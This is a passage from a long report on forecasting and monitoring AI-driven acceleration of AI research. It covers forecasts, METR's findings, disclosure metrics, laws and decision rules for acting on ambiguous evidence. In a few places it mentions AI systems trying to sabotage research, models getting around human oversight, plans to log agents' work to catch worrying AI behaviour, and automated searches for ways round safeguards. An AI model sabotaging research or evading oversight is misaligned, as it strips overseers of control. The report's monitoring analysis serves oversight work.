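Published forecasts give dates for the same process, and some are old enough to check. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median forecasts were later. The accompanying forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland starts with the full automation of coding in March 2027 and estimates how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI.

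| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | Years to the next milestone at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of coding | March 2027 | 5 | 4 |
| AI that matches the best human AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| AI much better than people at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

The 19 years of human work takes only about four months because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. At a steady multiplier of 25, it would take nine months.

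The forecast already includes strong diminishing returns. Its figures imply a D of about 1.7 in the first stage, 6 in the second and 32 in the third, so each doubling of speed requires much more progress than the last. The forecast still has superintelligence arriving 13 months after the automation of coding, because progress is so fast by then. These estimates are very uncertain, with an 80 per cent interval of 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year step and a range of June 2027 to after 2100 for superintelligence.

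If the deadline is the full automation of research, the automation of coding would come too late to serve as a warning. The forecast puts only four months between them, and the delays assumed above add up to nine months.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. METR's report later put the AI-driven speed-up at 1.7 times in November 2026, which is five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland and colleagues. If METR is right, the scenario underestimated this speed-up, the measure closest to the feedback loop, even though it overestimated progress on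 most of its measures.

### Forecasts revised in both directions

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the scenario's calculations and put the full automation of coding three to five years later than they had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before full automation. According to METR's figures, that estimate should have gone up instead.

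The forecasters then moved their dates part of the way back. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons had been doubling faster than they had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 led Kokotajlo to lower the 80 per cent time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. That lower requirement reflected his judgement rather than measured progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added methods based on coding uplift and revenue, but their dates barely changed.

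Less than three months later, METR's report surprised the forecasters. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. They now all expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. The forecasters used several methods to estimate when this will happen. The last column of the table counts from METR's report on 5 November and allows six months for a decision.

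| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Months left after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | None |
| Recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | 2 to 4 |
| Rising research uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 | 2 to 7 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 | About 7 |
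| Staff reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 | About 13 |

A separate simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought also gives 2027, but only on the assumption that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

The agreement between the methods is weaker than it seems, because several of them depend directly on METR's report, which Lifland and colleagues say influenced them more than any other evidence. If METR overestimated the speed-up, the estimates from those methods would all be too early. But the methods based on uplift reports and automation levels leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, which would make their estimates too late.

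### Other forecasts from November

Cotra reached an even earlier date from the same report. She started from the estimate that Anthropic's researchers are about ten times as productive with AI, and argued that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In the formula above, a doubled pace leaves less than a year only if D is below about 1.4. That is possible, but the argument holds only if the feedback stays strong for the whole year, and METR's measurement covers only the start of the process.

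It is too early to grade this forecast. Cotra's January forecast, which proved too cautious, put the 80th percentile for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 at around 40 hours. Models had reached about that level by November.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to full automation by the end of that year. In those data, Claude's share of "led" work rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A straight line from 1 to 26 per cent passes half in February 2027 and reaches 100 per cent a year later. An S-curve through the same points, the usual shape when a new technology spreads, would have passed half in October 2026 and would reach 90 per cent by about February 2027. Todd's dates are closer to the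 straight line. Even 100 per cent would not mean full automation, because people still supervise the work Claude leads.

In METR's 2025 pilot study, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. Assuming AI came to outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 and 18 per cent. The estimates changed little if AI was assumed to beat people at day-long tasks, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

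The last two-year period that could count starts around the start of 2027, so the question is still open. A steady doubling would not be enough, but continued acceleration from the current pace could be. Both groups' probabilities now look low, although METR's recent estimate covers only one company and uses a different baseline and measure of progress.

Other observers also shortened their forecasts in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even a couple of months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent, and warns that small differences in acceleration can change the date substantially.

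### What would give people longer

A shortage of computing power for experiments is the most likely source of extra time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. METR's report persuaded Davidson that the first link is much stronger than expected. It provided less evidence about the second link, where computing power could become the bottleneck. A doubled pace of progress without faster growth in training computation is evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck view, in which extra labour barely helps. It is still compatible with Davidson's preferred version, in which computing power limits progress to several times today's pace.

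Algorithms that help only at larger scales could also make researchers wait for bigger training runs. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident. Davidson concludes that an explosion "could still go either way".

How much warning time a bottleneck adds depends on when it takes effect. Forethought notes that training each new generation of models could take months. In the example with D = 1, v goes from 10 to infinity in under two months, so training time would certainly slow that stretch. But it would do little to slow the rise from 2 to 4, when people most need the time. Forethought also thinks better algorithms could shorten training runs.

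Tasks that AI finds hard could give people extra time well before research is fully automated because, by Amdahl's law, the parts of research that AI speeds up least limit the overall pace.

### What would give them less

Secrecy adds to the reporting delay and can also slow the decision. Governments and other companies may want to repeat METR's investigation before they act because parts of its assessment are redacted. Another 12-week assessment would take up about a third of the 8.7 months left at a doubled pace with D = 1.

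Unreleased models have the same effect on anyone who relies on public benchmarks. If a company releases its models four months after it starts using them for research, outsiders start measuring four months late. With D = 1, by the time a public model shows that the pace has doubled, the company's current pace would already be 3.7 times the old one.

Warning time would be shortest if the last bottleneck disappeared suddenly. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of research work instantly and people do the rest, so research goes five times as fast as before. The speed-up could stay at fivefold for a year, and an observer might reasonably conclude that it had levelled off. If one new model could then do the remaining 20 per cent, human labour would immediately stop limiting research, leaving only computing power and training time as limits. The speed of research would have given no warning, but testing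 the new model on the tasks people still did might have, if someone ran the tests before the company put the model to work.

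## Who monitors the pace of AI research, and with what data

A few AI companies hold most of the data that could give early warning of an intelligence explosion, and outsiders see only what those companies decide to release. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues called these releases "patchy" and voluntary. Researchers have since proposed specific measurements, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of them.

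### Seven measures of pace

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Seven concern how fast research is going and how much of it AI does. The rest mostly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. They rate each metric by how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive it is, meaning how much its release could harm the company.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
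|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skills | High | Low | Real research is messier than a test |
| Compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | It doesn't show what caused a gain |
| Staff surveys | High | Low | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Hours spent say little about results |
| Headcount | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies may keep hiring as long as some tasks need people |
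| Split of computing power | Moderate to high | High | Customer demand also changes the split |
| Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate | Bigger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |

Tests and surveys are the easiest metrics for companies to publish, but they are also among the easiest to distort. Surveys can still reveal things that nobody thought to measure. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, some worried that they were becoming less able to supervise Claude's work.

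To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. If researchers spent less time writing code and more time reviewing AI-written code, that would be strong evidence of automation in real work, which a benchmark can't provide. But staff may object to the monitoring, and the software would miss any thinking they do away from the screen.

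The split of computing power is probably the most informative of the seven. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing how much a company's own AI agents use with how much goes to serving customers. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if the agents' use quadruples while customers' use doubles, AI is probably doing more of the research. A full breakdown would also include computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks explains much of the speed-up at Anthropic.

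Someone who monitors only some of a company's models can wrongly conclude that its training has slowed sharply. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but the amount for other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. Those figures imply that the total computing power for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2 per cent.

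Outsiders can estimate some of these metrics, such as headcount from LinkedIn profiles and computing budgets from financial reports. The others require the company's cooperation. Most of them also measure automation that has already happened, so they would confirm a change more often than predict one.

### An inventory of research tasks

All these metrics depend on knowing what AI research consists of. Observers can use Toner and colleagues' ladder, described earlier, which runs from engineering up to research strategy, to judge roughly how far automation has gone.

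Their report groups the signs to watch into general AI capabilities, tests of AI research skills, and changes inside companies. Much of the evidence about the last group was anecdotal. One company employee at the workshop, for example, had used internal AI tools to create around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Anecdotes like this show that companies are automating some research work, but they don't measure how much faster research is going as a result.

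Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks in AI research, grouped into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It splits a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times, and rates how far current AI automates each one. Economists study automation with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs, but its closest match to an AI researcher has only 15 tasks, some as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers.

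| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request, with a person supervising |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Within three months both leading companies had published similar figures. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "led", as Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes it, nearly matches Epoch AI's rating of 4. OpenAI used the six phases to classify its agents' output. The two sets of results aren't comparable because Anthropic estimated how much of its research AI leads, while OpenAI counted how much text its agents produced in each phase.

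A simple count of automated tasks would be a poor guide to speed. Suppose AI does 57 of 60 tasks instantly, but the other three used to take up 20 per cent of researchers' time. Research can then go at most five times as fast. If AI also takes over one of those three tasks, which used to fill half of that remaining time, the limit doubles to ten times, although the share of automated tasks has risen only from 95 to 97 per cent. An inventory therefore needs to record how long each task takes as well as whether AI can do it.

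Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that the list is based on how people work. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, so a low rating for memo-writing might not indicate a bottleneck. They could also make progress in ways that aren't on the list.

### What companies publish

AI companies report test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and some also publish risk reports that assess whether their models are safe enough. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also released data about their own research.

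According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's release was unusually detailed. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 of computation a day on AI agents, over ten times the median, so growth in the total could come from a small group. OpenAI also found that researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of its main internal channels, and that one team had stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, but it can't be converted into a rate of progress.

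OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set the goal, defined it and judged by its own measurements that it had succeeded. Its figures are also hard to compare with a rival's because it counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

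Anthropic proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. It gave its own figures and encouraged competitors to do the same. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That would be more access than METR had in the autumn, when its access to Anthropic's systems was restricted.

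### Who checks from outside

METR has had the closest outside view so far. It tests public models and, when a company agrees, examines internal evidence. Anthropic supplied unpublished material for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report and its survey of only 16 staff.

METR's access depends on workable relations with the companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also describes how METR helps companies develop their safety policies. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, so there is little sign that these ties have softened its judgement, but they are a good reason to have more than one evaluator.

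Epoch AI works mostly from public information, so it can cover companies that refuse to cooperate, though it learns of their progress later. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, maintains the *Vals RSI Index* (2026), which scores models on research into network design, algorithms and training data. The index compares the models with published results, people and other leading models. Like other tests, it can show that a model could do research, but not how much research a company has handed over to the model.

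Government institutes also concentrate on what models can do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025, and their safeguards. The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly. A larger budget would pay for more tests, but CAISI would still need access to companies' records to measure the pace of their research.

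Outside monitoring also covers some companies much better than others. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic has the highest overall grade, partly because it is relatively transparent, and OpenAI leads on risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in the 2025 transparency index and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. The index scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three finished in the bottom half. Outsiders would probably notice an acceleration at one of these companies later than one at Anthropic.

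Detailed information is scarce even at the leading companies. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) described an October report as a "rare look" at how companies are trying to build self-improving AI.

### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws in California, New York or the European Union requires a company to report how fast its research is progressing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest. It requires each large developer to explain publicly how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send summaries of those risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use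 it to obtain them. A developer might mention in a summary that its research was accelerating if it thought this was dangerous, but it doesn't have to say by how much.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. That deadline would not help if an intelligence explosion began through a series of ordinary research successes, without an incident.

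The EU's AI Act has a broader reach, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document the computation they used for training. The European Commission can ask for those documents. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists the Act among the official texts that treat AI building better AI as a key concern. Records for successive models could show whether bigger training runs explain a speed-up in AI progress, but not how much computing power went into other experiments or into AI agents doing research.

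Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its powers over unreleased models are less clear. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which AI agents broke into outside systems. If they are right, the exemption could also cover much of the internal work that matters most for early warning.

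OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require transparency about risk management, incidents and how companies intend their models to behave, and to protect whistleblowers. It separately recommends that companies and industry bodies share information about automation trends. One of its criteria for policies is that they shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Voluntary disclosure can do that, because a company that publishes its data helps rivals that publish nothing.

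### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Companies could instead agree to report a single measure of capability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss, the same quantity that appears in the scaling laws described earlier. If a model always gives a one in ten chance to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 10. Lower is better.

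The measure needs no human graders, and it changes smoothly as models improve, so small gains are visible. But companies would have to use the same text, which no model had trained on, and allow for differences in how models divide text into pieces.

But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, which is a particular problem for early warning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing research tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. If regulators set a limit on perplexity, a company near the limit would have a strong incentive to improve its models this way, because its score would barely change.

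A company could also game the measure. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 7 and its developer wants it to look weaker. The developer could cut every probability the model assigns by a tenth and spread the difference evenly over all possible words. This would raise the perplexity to as much as 7.8 without ever changing the model's first choice of word. Only an inspector with access to the model, and not just the score, could detect this.

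Even honestly reported scores could fail to show an acceleration, because some text is impossible to predict and loss can't fall below a minimum. If the minimum is 1.7 and three successive models have losses of 2.0, 1.85 and 1.775, each new model halves the remaining gap to the minimum. Their perplexities are 7.4, 6.4 and 5.9, which looks like a slowdown because the score falls by less each time. Analysts could correct for this if they knew the minimum, but they have to estimate it.

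Perplexity could still be useful alongside other measures. If companies regularly reported it for unreleased models, along with the amount of computation used to train them, outsiders could see much sooner whether the first stage of training was becoming more efficient.

### Secrecy and verification

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some data private. If a company published a detailed breakdown of its computing power, rivals would learn how much it has and how productively it uses that power. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computation their initial training runs used. Data on which experiments are succeeding could also help rivals move faster, so careless disclosure could speed up the research being monitored.

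Outsiders can't check a company's claims if the company keeps all the evidence to itself. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations could run staff surveys to a common standard, as such organisations already do with benchmarks.

In a private audit, an outside organisation examines the raw data and publishes its conclusions. METR's assessment of Anthropic was close to this, and it produced a far better estimate than public data could. Because of the redactions, readers had to trust METR's judgement of the cause. That judgement would be easier to trust if a second organisation analysed the same data independently, because the public could see whether the two agreed without seeing the data. However, a company that volunteers for an audit can set its terms or decline the next one.

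Industry aggregates would protect individual companies better. Each company would report to a government body or another trusted organisation, which would publish only the combined figure. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting for the split of computing power and the capital share of research spending, among other metrics. But an average can hide a single company's acceleration. If one of five equally weighted companies doubles its pace while the others keep theirs, the average rises by only 20 per cent. Aggregates also need several participants, because with only two, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own.

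A subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. It would be most useful for checking whether a company had misled the public or the government. It is less suitable for early warning, because investigators first need a reason to ask and some idea of which records exist, and the company may challenge the order in court. In the earlier example where a doubled pace left 8.7 months to respond, a six-month dispute would use up most of that time. A subpoena also can't obtain measurements the company never made, so it would work better if the law already required companies to keep certain records.

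Publishing data after a delay has a similar problem. Six-month-old figures are less useful to rivals, but also less useful as a warning. A government body could receive the figures immediately and the public could receive them later, if the government had staff who could interpret them.

Companies could also publish relative figures. For example, a company could report its computing power for experiments as a multiple of what its old trend implied, and an auditor could confirm the number. Rivals would learn something about the company's growth but little about its methods, since the figure wouldn't reveal the total or what the experiments were for. Such a figure from Anthropic would also help show what caused its speed-up, because the more its computing power for experiments has grown, the less of the speed-up has to be attributed to AI.

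## Deciding what to do when the signs are ambiguous

Better monitoring would reduce the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion but not remove it, so companies and governments have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that an explosion is under way, F the cost of acting when there isn't one, and M the cost of failing to act when there is. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·F and doing nothing has an expected cost of p·M, so acting is better when

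p > F / (F + M)

Someone who thinks missing an explosion would be four times as bad as a needless six-month halt to training frontier models should support the halt once the probability of an explosion exceeds 20 per cent. If they think it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

New evidence changes the decision only if it moves p across the threshold for halting. Suppose an alarm raises p from 10 to 23 per cent. If failing to halt when necessary is 4 times as bad as halting needlessly, the threshold is 20 per cent, so the alarm justifies a halt. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent, and a halt was already justified. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and a halt still isn't justified. People who agree about every indicator can therefore disagree about what to do because they weigh the two errors differently.

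The losses also fall on different people. A company that halts alone may lose customers to rivals, so it bears most of F, while everyone shares M. If M is 99 times F for society, but the company counts only a tenth of M, it will wait until p is about 9 per cent.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes a single choice between acting now and never acting, and that acting prevents the whole loss. In practice, people can also wait for better evidence. Waiting may avoid a needless halt, but if the explosion is real, it gives up a share d of the loss that an immediate halt would have prevented. If the wait reveals the truth, it is the better choice when

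p · d · M < (1 − p) · F

| | M is 4 times F | M is 99 times F |
|---|---|---|
| Probability needed to act | 20% | 1% |
| Probability needed if acting prevents only half the loss | 33% | 2% |
| Largest d at which waiting is better, if p is 30% | 58% | 2.4% |

Waiting is worth less than the last row suggests, because a few more months of data rarely resolve the ambiguity. In the earlier example, it took ten months or more to distinguish a change in the pace of progress from noise.

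Smaller steps need less evidence. Suppose recording everything a company's AI agents do would cost a twentieth as much as a halt and prevent a quarter of the loss. With a cost ratio of 4, recording is worthwhile once p exceeds about 5 per cent. Reversible steps also need less evidence, because people can end them and avoid further costs if the alarm turns out to be false.

Some responses take so long to prepare that the work has to start before anyone knows whether they will be needed. For example, if rival companies are going to slow down together, each needs a way to check that the others are complying. Building that system doesn't commit anyone to a slowdown, so it should take a much lower probability of an intelligence explosion to justify building it than to justify the slowdown itself.

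### Anthropic's year of changing answers

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of the pace of progress that automation plausibly explains. This threshold shows how hard it is to decide what to do when the signs are ambiguous, even with the best data.

| Date in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic reports that the risk from automated research is very low |
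| August | Anthropic reports that AI has sped up its research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may recognise an acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, but that this is uncertain |
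| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on the progress it expects |

In February, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating research in a key field. Anthropic had therefore released the model before some of the best evidence for its safety was available.

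Anthropic changed the threshold before its next report, as its *Risk Report* (2026) for August notes, so the two reports applied slightly different tests. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August report, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." But according to Zinner, most of the researchers who worked on the question, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

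On 2 November Anthropic added to its investor filings that it had previously identified an acceleration only afterwards. Eight days later it removed the statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner points out that in the new filing Anthropic doesn't name the future models behind the decision or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

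### How the definition decides the answer

The choice of baseline alone could change the result. The ratio of 1.9 comes from dividing about 29 index points a year by the 15 points a year before October 2025. But Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the company's fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much, and its progress just before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period had reached 20 points a year, the ratio would be 1.45.

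Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came mainly from causes other than AI. If the faster pace of late 2025 counts as progress without much AI help, it arguably belongs in the baseline, which would put the threshold further away.

The averaging period matters just as much. Suppose progress ran at 1.5 times the old pace for nine months and then at twice the old pace for three. The average for the year is about 1.6, below the threshold, but the last three months are at 2. A shorter period detects a change sooner, but a single strong model can skew it more easily. Anthropic avoided this choice in November by relying on expected progress, which allows an earlier warning but replaces a measurement with a forecast.

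The judge's standard of proof also affects the answer. Given METR's very uncertain estimate of about 2, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 was perhaps 50%. A judge who needs only a plausible crossing would have declared the threshold met by July, but one who wants near certainty would still be waiting.

Different judges reached different answers. On 6 November Cotra concluded from METR's public report and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's team did not all agree on the size of the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic makes the final decision and also has the most to gain or lose from it.

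### What crossing it requires

If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, according to Zinner. It also plans to carry out ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports for outsiders to review. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down or stop.

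Anthropic had already finished one of these tasks. It planned to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to look for such workarounds. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met that goal for its biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, using an automated system.

The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." In its 2 November filing, the company told investors that it had no plan for Claude to build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. 杨 (2026) adds in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

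EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes plans for a broader framework that would cover the speed of research as well as the release of dangerous models. The target date is 66 days after Anthropic declared the threshold met. At twice the old pace, 66 days of research equals more than four months of ordinary progress.

### The argument that there is no fire alarm

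Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2017 that people should not expect a clear signal. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. The smoke was reported by 75 per cent of people who were alone, but by 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

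Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm's main purpose is to make it socially acceptable to react, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought AI would produce no equivalent. Each advance would be ambiguous, and experts would go on disagreeing until it was nearly too late. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was very unlikely about three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky therefore thought that anyone who waited for agreement would act too late.

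Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that alarms matter less than claimed, even in real fires, and that groups often respond to growing evidence of danger without an alarm.

The reaction to METR's report gives each of them some support. Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, and several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. But other analysts attributed much of the speed-up to computing power or a late change in training methods, and Mowshowitz was surprised only that so many people were surprised. The evidence changed many informed people's minds about timing, but it didn't produce agreement on the cause or on what to do.

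Another reply is that people can create an alarm by agreeing beforehand on what will count as one. A smoke detector works this way, because its threshold is set in advance and nobody has to decide during a fire how much smoke should trigger it.

### Commitments fixed in advance

A company that sets its threshold early can choose it before a profitable model is at stake. Outsiders can then compare what the company does with what it promised, and rivals can plan around it. But the company has to choose when it knows least, so it may pick a threshold that measures the wrong thing. If it keeps its promise, it may also lose its lead to a rival that made none.

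In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if it could not show the risks were acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute over this between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed the change among several signs that the company was not living up to its stated concern about safety. He also objected that Anthropic had added a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of its models, where an explosion would probably begin.

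Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can do more to raise industry standards if it stays at the frontier, and pointed to costly decisions it had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological requests very strictly. Those decisions are stronger evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue than that it would give up its lead, which a unilateral pause would require.

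According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would mainly change who was ahead. But every leading company can make that argument, and if they all do, none will go first. In November, the Center for AI Safety cited Anthropic's dropped commitments when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company."

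A good early threshold leaves a safety margin, so a model crosses it before anything bad has happened, and the company can easily conclude that the threshold was too strict. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to rewrite thresholds in this situation and argues that they should honour the original ones anyway. METR thought the July models posed little risk but had plausibly crossed the line, which is what one would expect from an early warning that worked.

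### Graduated responses

Under a graduated policy, a company takes stronger measures as the evidence gets stronger. For example, it might record all its AI agents' work once AI had plausibly sped up progress 1.5-fold, admit outside evaluators at 2-fold, and delay new models if the pace kept rising. That way, the whole response doesn't depend on a single disputed number. But progress could accelerate through several stages before anyone had measured the first, and the company could dispute each one in turn.

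Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require frontier companies to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He expects AI to bring large benefits in medicine and reducing poverty, and thinks the danger depends heavily on how developers build and test their models.

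The wait would slow progress more as research sped up. Suppose work on the next model stopped completely for 90 days. A six-month development cycle would take nine months, cutting the pace by a third, while a one-month cycle would take four months, cutting it by three-quarters. The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working.

The wait would also give evaluators time to examine a model before it affects its successor, though perhaps not enough. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 12 weeks, which is longer than 60 days and just short of 90. Regulators would have to define "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. OpenAI's proposal to set limits using perplexity is one attempt at this, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

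Critics disagree about whose interests the plan serves. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Evaluation costs could favour established companies, but a wait that applied only to much stronger frontier models would hardly affect small companies.

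Critics can also object that Amodei's company isn't following his proposals. On 12 September he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Chan and Huamani contrast this with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The contrast shows how little a company's stated support for a coordinated slowdown affects its own pace, but it doesn't show that such a slowdown is a bad idea.

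### Precaution before proof

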